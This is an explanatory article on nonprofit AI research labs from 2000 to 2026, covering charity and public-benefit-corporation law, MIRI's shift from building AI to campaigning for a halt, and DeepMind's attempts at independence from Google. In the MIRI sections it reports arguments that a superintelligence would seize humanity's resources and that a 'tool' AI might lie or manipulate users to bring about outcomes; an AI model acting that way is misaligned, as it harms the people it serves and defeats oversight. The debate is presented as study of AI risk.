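# Nonprofit AI research labs and the disputes over their goals, from 2000 to 2026

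## What a nonprofit AI lab is and why legal form matters

A nonprofit AI lab is a research organisation that works on advanced artificial intelligence and has no owners, so it must use whatever it earns or receives for its stated purpose. The Singularity Institute, which began in the United States in 2000, was an early example. OpenAI, which later made the chatbot ChatGPT, also started as a nonprofit, in 2015. DeepMind (London, 2010) and Anthropic (San Francisco, 2021) had similar aims but were companies from the start. People at all four have said that they want advanced AI to benefit humanity, and much of their history consists of disputes over what that requires and who should make the final decisions. Legal form often comes up in these disputes because it determines who may take the profits and who can sue if the organisation abandons its purpose.

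### AGI and the distrust of ordinary companies

The technology at issue is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though the term has no standard definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a 1997 definition, written with international security in mind, under which AGI would be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of the principles by which it would pursue its mission, uses an economic test, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind uses five levels instead of a single threshold. Without a shared definition, the parties to any promise that takes effect when AGI arrives may disagree about whether it has arrived.

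The economic definition also helps explain why founders distrusted the ordinary company. If a machine can do most paid work, its owner could end up with much of what people now earn, and a good deal of power. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also expresses a fear that the last stage of development will turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. A firm that answers to investors has an obvious reason to keep racing. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law professor Lévesque (2026) finds the same premise at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that the effects of AI on society are too important to leave to corporate incentives alone.

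Corporate law gives this distrust some support. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors of a conventional corporation may consider workers, customers or the public only as far as doing so helps shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). In an interview for Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a company developing AGI could face the same conflict, which helps explain the founders' worry.

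### How a US charity works

Under American law, a scientific research organisation can qualify as a charity even if it does nothing to relieve poverty. The usual form is the 501(c)(3) organisation, named after a section of the tax code. It must operate exclusively for exempt purposes, and none of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. In return, it is exempt from federal income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It can charge for services, pay good salaries and run a surplus, but it cannot pay out that surplus as dividends and has no shares to sell. Its directors often choose their own successors, so people outside the board may have no vote.

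Assets given for a charitable purpose come with a legal duty to use them only for that purpose. In the disputes over OpenAI, "charitable trust" refers to this duty. Lawyers also use the term more strictly. According to *Protecting Donor Intent*, a fifty-state survey by Philanthropy Roundtable, which argues for donors' rights, a gift creates a charitable trust only if the donor clearly intends a trust, provides the property and has a charitable purpose. Most gifts simply support a charity's work and create no trust. The charity must still pursue its purposes and respect any specific restriction in the gift agreement, but the donor usually has no right to sue.

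How much a charity's stated purpose restricts it depends a lot on the wording. Beryl Buck left money in trust for charitable purposes within Marin County, California. When the trustee asked a court for permission to spend more widely, the attorney general objected and the court refused, calling the geographic limit "unequivocal". OpenAI's application for tax exemption, which Lévesque quotes, gave a much broader goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It is much easier for a court to establish that money has left Marin County than that a lab has stopped benefiting humanity as a whole, particularly when the lab's directors sincerely believe it hasn't.

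Such wording leaves room for mission drift, in which an organisation's conduct or stated purpose gradually moves away from its original purpose. Drift need not break any rule. Each step may be defensible, and the people taking it may see it as adapting to new facts. Courts also sometimes openly approve a change of purpose. Under the doctrine of *cy pres*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a judge can redirect a gift when the charity can no longer carry out the donor's exact terms.

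### Who can enforce the purpose

The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a dishonest trustee, but a charity's beneficiary is the public, so the state attorney general sues on the public's behalf. The ALI Adviser, in an extract from a draft restatement of charity law, traces this role to the English Crown, whose law officers defended subjects unable to defend themselves. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, describes how they oversee the sale of a charitable hospital's assets to a for-profit buyer, a transaction that closely resembles those at issue in the later fights over AI labs. For OpenAI, the relevant attorneys general have been those of Delaware and California. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees and other charities petitioned both to block OpenAI's planned restructuring.

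Relying on the attorney general alone leaves gaps in oversight. Goodwin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, argues that attorneys general find it virtually impossible to monitor how every charity uses its restricted gifts. In 2005, she counted only thirteen states with a department for charities in the attorney general's office. An attorney general can also decide, for good or bad reasons, not to act.

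Donors can rarely sue to enforce the terms of a gift. The traditional rule bars them from suing unless they kept some right in the gift, such as a clause that sends the money elsewhere if the charity breaks the terms. Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina have statutes that let donors sue. Delaware lets the creator of a charitable trust sue, but this doesn't cover someone who made a plain gift. California's courts have been somewhat more generous. A foundation that gave $1 million for a chair in surgery at UCLA won the right to enforce its terms, because the agreement named another use for the money if UCLA failed to comply, and the court treated that as a contract. Another California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority over an alleged diversion of its assets. Musk reached trial by claiming that he had attached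 terms to the $38 million in seed money he gave OpenAI, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

### Companies under charities, and the public benefit corporation

A charity may own all or part of a company. The shares are charitable assets, and any dividends or sale proceeds the charity receives must serve its purpose. Outside investors in the same company keep their own part of the profits. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) describes how OpenAI took this route in 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's direction and capped investors' returns.

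The subsidiary's successor and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company that has shareholders, can pay dividends and can list on a stock market. It differs from other for-profit companies in its directors' duties. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. In its certificate, Anthropic promises to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

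The requirement to "balance" gives directors wide discretion. The statute treats them as having done their duty if a decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so members of the public have no claim under these provisions. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report.

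Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026. Two existing investors had financed a private PBC on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders complained that the directors' committee had not properly tested the market for a better deal. The court dismissed the case. Directors selling control of an ordinary company must get shareholders the best value reasonably available. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that PBC directors must still balance all three interests in such a sale. A PBC board in Twitter's position could therefore refuse a high offer for the sake of its mission. The same latitude protects a board that favours its investors, if it acts with care and has no conflict of interest.

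Because the directors have so much discretion, it matters who elects them. A controlling shareholder can fill the board with people who share its view of the right balance. It can also block changes to the certificate, including to the clause that states the public benefit, or help the board pass them. OpenAI left its nonprofit in control of the PBC. Anthropic divides the power to elect directors. According to Ortutay, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects three of the seven, and other shareholders elect three more, with the founders holding 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control has to consent.

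There is little evidence on whether a guardian of this sort can hold out against investors. Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that have ever put a mission guardian with power over investors inside a for-profit structure. One failed, and another had already "melted down once". Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written on such arrangements, thinks OpenAI's conversion to a PBC does not solve the underlying problem.

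### Ten million dollars, given or invested

Suppose one person gives $10 million to a charity that does AI research, with no special terms, and another invests $10 million in a PBC valued at $1 billion, receiving 1% of the shares. Ten years later both labs have done very well, and the PBC lists on a stock exchange at $50 billion. If it has issued no new shares since the investment, the investor's stake is worth $500 million. The investor can sell the shares, vote them, and collect any dividends. Before the listing, an investor who thought the directors were neglecting the public benefit would have needed to join with holders of another 1% to sue. After the listing, the investor can sue alone because the stake is far above the $2 million threshold.

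A donor to a nonprofit AI lab gets a tax deduction in the year of the gift but owns no part of the lab. The lab must use the value of its research for its charitable purpose. If it moves that research into a company and sells shares, the new shareholders can profit from work the gift paid for, but the gift gives the donor no claim to those profits. A donor who objects can write to the attorney general, which is the main remedy available.

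Donors who attach written terms to a gift may still be unable to sue to enforce them. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of a law textbook, reprints a Missouri case in which two executors gave an anti-abortion charity about $8 million, most of it for media campaigns and on condition that the charity raise matching funds. The charity's president signed the terms for the first $4.2 million. The executors later alleged that the charity had raised no matching funds and that nearly half of what it had spent from that gift went on administration. The appeal court assumed that their account was true but held that they could not sue, because they had not made the gift in trust and had kept no right to take it back.

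### Why compute pushes a lab towards investors

A lab's main cost is compute, the processing power it uses to train and run its models. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute, against revenue of $4.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At that rate, Musk's $38 million would last less than seven hours. A charity can raise money from gifts, grants, loans and customers, but it cannot sell shares, which people buy when they want a large return on a large risk. OpenAI's founders had also decided that safety and policy advocacy would not be enough and that the lab had to be at the cutting edge, which was expensive. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, singles out the need for more capital in explaining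 the new structure of 2019. Customers now cover far more of the cost. Anthropic lost $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) estimates that the infrastructure the largest labs are planning will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. Lévesque concludes that the big AI companies, whatever their legal form, choose money when it conflicts with their mission. A lab can avoid much of this pressure if its research needs little compute, but it then cannot build the largest models.

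### The organisations

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form at founding | Legal form in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | US charity | US charity |
| DeepMind, now Google DeepMind | 2010 | Private company in the UK | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company |
| Allen Institute for AI (AI2) | 2014 | US charity | US charity |
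| OpenAI | 2015 | US charity | US charity (the OpenAI Foundation) in control of a PBC (OpenAI Group) |
| EleutherAI | 2020 | Informal group of volunteers | US charity |
| Anthropic | 2021 | PBC | PBC with shares on the stock market |
| LawZero | 2025 | Nonprofit in Canada | Nonprofit in Canada |

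## The Singularity Institute: from building AI to opposing it, 2000 to 2026

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than people as soon as it could. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it campaigns for an international halt to that work. Much of the change came from the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute at twenty, and of people who disagreed with him. The institute has been a US charity almost from the start, with donors and no investors, so it had no shareholders pressing it to change.

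### The plan of 2000

Yudkowsky and his circle used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to get there with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the abilities it gained each time. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI might prevent this if it came first.

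He wanted a nonprofit because donors could deduct their gifts and foundations could make grants. In time, he hoped, Silicon Valley millionaires would provide most of the money. He expected to start with one or two full-time developers and have open-source volunteers and a new AI industry do the rest of the programming. He wrote that supporters should fight attempts to regulate AI and evade the regulations if they passed. If American law became too inconvenient, the open-source project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

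Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky soon dropped the open-source plan because he decided that a private team might do the job with fewer resources. In April 2001 the institute announced that it had charity status and that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The institute produced little software. It began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

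### Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's change of view

The word "Friendly" in the tax filings had a technical meaning. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for an AI that is benevolent because of how its designers have built its goals. Such an AI need not be sociable or even pleasant to talk to. In the 1990s he had thought that designers didn't need to make an AI benevolent. If moral truths existed, a superintelligence would discover them, and if they didn't, building one would destroy nothing of value. By 2001 he accepted that designers had to build in the benevolence, though he still expected them to succeed.

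Yudkowsky dates his real change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising that his 1997 AI proposals, as far as they made sense at all, would have killed him and everyone else. He had acknowledged that risk in his arguments without ever feeling that it could happen. Now he saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science and ran the best project in the field. He decided to write no code until he knew that it was safe. This was embarrassing for someone who had promised to build an AI, because other researchers respected people who had code or at least a funded plan to write some.

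The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) later set out the reasoning more formally. It accepts that an artificial agent would have no reason to share human motives such as lust for power. But almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to take the resources people now use. The danger arises if the designers fail to give the machine goals that include human welfare, even without malice or a malfunction. Yudkowsky thought such goals were a very small target among all possible goals.

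The essay, a recollection written six years after the event, describes a smaller change than it may seem to, because Yudkowsky still meant to build an AI once he knew how to make it Friendly. Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected to this order of work in a comment under the essay. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things and take longer than whoever built the first powerful AGI. Another reader answered that there was no point in getting there faster without knowing that the plan led somewhere good. The founders of DeepMind, and later of OpenAI, acted on something closer to Legg's view.

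### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The institute itself went on supporting people who were trying to build AGI. In 2008, it and Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly funded the launch of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code. Goertzel became the institute's director of research, although by his own account OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

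In 2010 he published an essay against what he took to be the institute's central belief. Its sympathisers had filled the comments on his blog with pleas for OpenCog to fail, and one had compared going ahead without certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), defined the Scary Idea as the claim that advancing towards AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from four premises:

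1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. An AGI that reached a certain level would probably improve itself very rapidly, in a "hard takeoff" that people had little hope of stopping.
4. Unless its design was provably Friendly, a hard takeoff would probably produce something that did not respect people's right to exist.

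Goertzel found only the first of these reasonably plausible. He noted that human values had changed throughout history and thought them fairly robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be somewhat gradual. He said nobody could estimate the odds of a takeoff's possible outcomes without experiments on early systems.

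He also doubted that the institute's remedy could work, because a proof of safety would depend on assumptions about physics, which scientists revise, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody had. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. He proposed building artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots and studying how they behaved, ethically as well as intellectually. People could then decide, with far better knowledge, whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangerous technology. He argued that waiting would also do harm, since people were dying of diseases that AGI could help cure.

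Defenders of the institute replied that he had misunderstood the point about fragile values. They worried mainly that programmers would find it much harder than they expected to give a machine roughly human values, and less that a machine with such values would drift away from them. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay already contained an answer to the complaint that the institute had shown catastrophe to be possible but not likely. If only a small share of possible designs are safe, a builder who doesn't know which ones they are has no reason to expect to pick one. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, added that building a safe Nanny might require solving the whole problem of Friendly AI first.

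Goertzel and the institute had similar attitudes to technology. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel agree that involuntary death is bad, that technology could prevent it, and that humanity is on a risky course. The main disagreement was over whether early systems would give warning. Experiments of the kind Goertzel wanted are the obvious way to learn about AGI if it improves gradually and in plain view, but they might themselves cause a catastrophe if an artificial toddler could suddenly become far more capable. In 2010 neither side had evidence that could settle this, and the institute had published no safe design that would refute Goertzel's doubts about proof.

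### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected for different reasons. In a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a good place to give money. Two years later he made the full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, raising three objections to the institute's ideas and several more to how it was run.

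Karnofsky first argued that an AGI built to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for the institute's design, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security, despite decades of practice. He thought launching an all-powerful machine based on an untested theory would probably end far worse.

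His second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which Karnofsky called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He thought that an AGI could work as a tool, as nearly all software did, and that people could use it to study the safety of agents before building any. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on Friendly agents.

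Finally, he thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific, because specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

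Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky each answered some of Karnofsky's objections. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, perhaps impossible, but said this counted against the work only if a safer alternative existed, so Karnofsky's first objection depended on his second. He answered the charge of being too specific by saying that the risk did not require a sudden takeoff, since machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people wanted. He said the institute needed a team of experts who could judge which research would stay relevant as AI changed. Karnofsky replied that the more broadly the institute defined its job, the more impressive it had to be before a donor should trust it.

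In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty lies in turning the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics. A machine rewarded for the accuracy of what its user believes might tell a sick man that he will certainly die, leading him to kill himself and make the prediction true. A machine rewarded for good outcomes might lie to bring them about. Nor could the user always check the advice. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and biologists might be unable to confirm that a suggested DNA sequence would cure cancer. Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for permission, noting that cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds. These are strong arguments against the idea that tools are safe by nature, but weaker against Karnofsky's more modest claim that they are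 safer than agents. Yudkowsky also allowed that a tool might be the best design.

On the running of the institute, Muehlhauser conceded much of the case before Karnofsky published it.

| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's answer |
|---|---|
| It had produced no clear, compelling arguments for its views | Many were vague, and writing them up properly took resources it lacked |
| Few impressive people endorsed it | Generally true, but it had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
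| It avoided tests of its own competence | It should test itself where it could, but forecasts over 30 years give little quick feedback |
| Its staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational | They were probably more rational than most people but had often overestimated by how much |
| It spent its time on blogging and rationality training instead of AI | It needed more supporters and a few million dollars a year before it could form a research team |
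| In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, out of a budget of $541,080 | The board had reported the theft knowing that donors would punish it for doing so |

Readers pressed Muehlhauser about the theft in the comments under his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). The theft had cost the institute more than a fifth of a year's budget. He admitted that no outside accountant had audited the institute's books and said he was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare them for an audit.

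### A new name and a research programme

The institute was then best known for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had started in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. DeepMind's founders met investors through the conference. In December 2012 the institute sold the summit, along with its own name and web domain, to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The following month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The sale removed one of the distractions from research that Karnofsky had complained about.

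He kept talking to its leaders. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky telling him that Yudkowsky's own next job was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Over the next few years MIRI's researchers worked on the mathematics of agents that reason about themselves and about a world larger than they are. In 2016 they published a paper on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

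### Private research, and its failure

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, which relied on engineers as well as mathematicians. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, described its purpose as "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700, but a good student can now handle it because later mathematicians found the right concepts. He thought ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. Among other things, his team hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent (the method of repeated small adjustments used to train modern AI) whose workings people could understand from the start.

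Soares said that MIRI would not release the technical details any time soon. It had decided to keep its research private by default, partly, according to the *Timeline*, because publishing could be dangerous. In 2000, by contrast, Yudkowsky had wanted strangers all over the world to write the code. The secrecy also made Karnofsky's complaint about feedback harder to answer. Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work, and they now could not check whether he was right to be excited about it. Hiring was slow. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counted three new research staff since the fundraiser of late 2017 and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019.

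MIRI admitted in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the new research had made "limited progress". In a passage quoted in *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, a notice on the forum LessWrong, Soares wrote more bluntly that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort, and he had no replacement ready. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee rated the earlier mathematical work much more highly because other researchers had taken up many of its ideas.

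### The campaign for a halt

The success of ChatGPT and similar systems gave MIRI a large audience just as it was losing hope that it could solve the problem. In 2023 Yudkowsky called publicly for a moratorium on advanced AI. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he was willing to see governments enforce it by destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Soares became president that year, and Malo Bourgon took over as chief executive. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI now put policy and public communication before technical research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until researchers understood such systems much better. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change but wondered whether people hired for technical skill and optimism about solving the problem could do this work.

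In 2012 MIRI's leaders thought such a ban hopeless. Muehlhauser explained to a sceptical reader that governments can track nuclear weapons because they require rare materials and heavy equipment, whereas AI research requires "a few computers", and an inspector could not tell dangerous code from other code. Part of this argument is weaker now that AI is so expensive, because a lab that needs billions of dollars' worth of compute is easier to find than a programmer with a few machines. Yudkowsky assumes that the dangerous work happens in large buildings when he talks of airstrikes. Muehlhauser's other reason, that governments and companies have huge incentives to build AGI, still applies.

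Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it or why. Their argument applies to charities trying to benefit humanity as well as to companies seeking profit.

### Money and the change of mission

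Donors can pressure a charity much as investors pressure a company, so the absence of shareholders doesn't prove that MIRI changed its position because of argument alone. But some of its early backers seem to have wanted something different. Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06, and Kurzweil was an adviser. After watching both men speak at the Summit, Karnofsky thought they disagreed with the institute about AI, because Thiel wanted faster innovation and Kurzweil trusted in transparency and strong institutions. If Karnofsky was right, Yudkowsky led the institute away from the views of its most famous supporters.

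Lack of money also did not force MIRI to admit in 2020 that its main research had failed. It told supporters in the same notice that its finances were good and that it would hold no winter fundraiser. It had expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million that year, at least eleven times its 2009 budget. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky went on to lead, gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then. Longterm Wiki, citing ProPublica, puts MIRI's 2021 revenue at $25.6 million, partly because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it several million dollars' worth of the currency.

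MIRI could also change course easily because it had no product, customers or investors expecting a return. A company that had sold shares on the promise of AGI would have found it much harder to oppose building it. Yudkowsky's 2002 argument did not turn the institute against AI by itself, and the institute was still helping to fund OpenCog in 2008. Its leaders made a worldwide halt their main cause only after their own research had failed and other labs had shown how quickly they could advance without it.

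## DeepMind and its attempts to become independent of Google, 2010 to 2023

DeepMind was a private company, but its founders spent years trying to get some of the protections of a nonprofit. They started it in London in 2010 to build general intelligence and use it to solve the world's other problems. They sold it to Google in 2014 and then asked for a legal structure like a charity's, arguing that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind now develops the models behind Google's products.

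### The founders and their first investors

Demis Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Shane Legg, who had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that nobody could solve Friendliness without a concrete design. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had been friends with Hassabis since school.

DeepMind built systems and observed how they behaved, which suited Legg's view. Hassabis thought a program should learn from experience, as he had learned chess. The lab concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a reward when they work, and gradually favours the ones that bring more reward. Games were useful for training because they supply a score and a program can play them thousands of times faster than a person can.

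Hassabis first presented DeepMind publicly at the Singularity Institute's summit in August 2010. The journalist Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous interviews, that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. He had said at the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, so he was unlikely to ask the founders to slow down.

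Elon Musk, another early investor, met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. According to *The control key* (2023), Musk told him in the canteen of his rocket factory that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis advised him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk took the advice seriously, and fear of Google's lead became one of his motives for founding OpenAI.

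### The sale and its conditions

DeepMind doesn't seem to have needed a buyer. Hodson reports that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said he sold mainly because Google's enormous computing power would get him to AGI sooner. He knew he was "sort of underselling". He was speaking as a Google executive twelve years later, but he had also turned down a higher offer from Facebook, which supports his account. Reported prices range from about $500 million to £400 million (about $660 million at the time). Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%, which would have earned Thiel about £70 million.

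Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. He wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control, and he expected DeepMind to stay in London and operate as a separate unit. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and reportedly also promised not to put DeepMind's technology to military use.

One person familiar with the sale gave Hodson the most detailed account of the board. According to this person, Google and DeepMind signed a contract before the sale called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it, and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over the lab's intellectual property. A second person, who was close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

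Hodson's source believed that the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but that depends on who could enforce it. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties, Google could probably have made DeepMind accept new terms after the sale, because it then owned DeepMind. The board's power over AGI also began only when AGI arrived, and there was no agreed definition of when that would be.

The public learned of the board through a leak to The Information, a news site, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed. Three years after the sale, according to an article carried by the Oxford Martin School, the company still would not say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. The board reportedly met only once, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

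### Freedom within Google

For several years Google interfered little. The founders no longer owned the company, but they had some leverage. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want them to leave for Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, especially in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in front of an audience of 280 million. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran its parent company, Alphabet, was also sympathetic.

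Hassabis used this freedom to pass up commercial opportunities. People familiar with the episodes told reporters that he turned down a joint venture with OpenAI around 2019. He later gave low priority to a project to apply AI to financial trading, although DeepMind had held exploratory talks about it with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager.

DeepMind's health division had less protection. Suleyman had set it up in 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because Streams used sensitive hospital records, he promised that DeepMind would never link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services, and he appointed an independent panel to review the division's work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that it would absorb DeepMind's. Records that hospitals released under freedom of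 information law show that DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products.

One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind's spokesperson had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. The members could criticise the transfer to Google but had no power to stop it.

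### The plan for a company without owners

The founders wanted something more binding than promises and panels. Nearly everything known about their plans comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Parmy Olson, who later wrote the book *Supremacy* (2024) about DeepMind and OpenAI, broke the story in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. Her sources said that DeepMind's senior managers had negotiated for years for an independent legal structure, according to passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. One of the founders' ideas was to use a legal structure common among nonprofits.

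The founders reportedly called the organisation they had in mind a "global interest company". British law has no such category, so they considered an existing form, the company limited by guarantee, which many British charities use. Such a company has no shares. Its members usually elect the directors, and each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. If the company is a charity, its members can't take any of its profits.

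This would have required Google to give up its shares in DeepMind and its claim to any profits. Google would also have lost the power to choose the directors, unless it kept a majority of the members' votes. The founders said they were concerned about who controlled the technology, not who received the money, but Google could hardly give up control without risking the money. If DeepMind built AGI, the right to decide how to use it might be worth more than the rest of Google.

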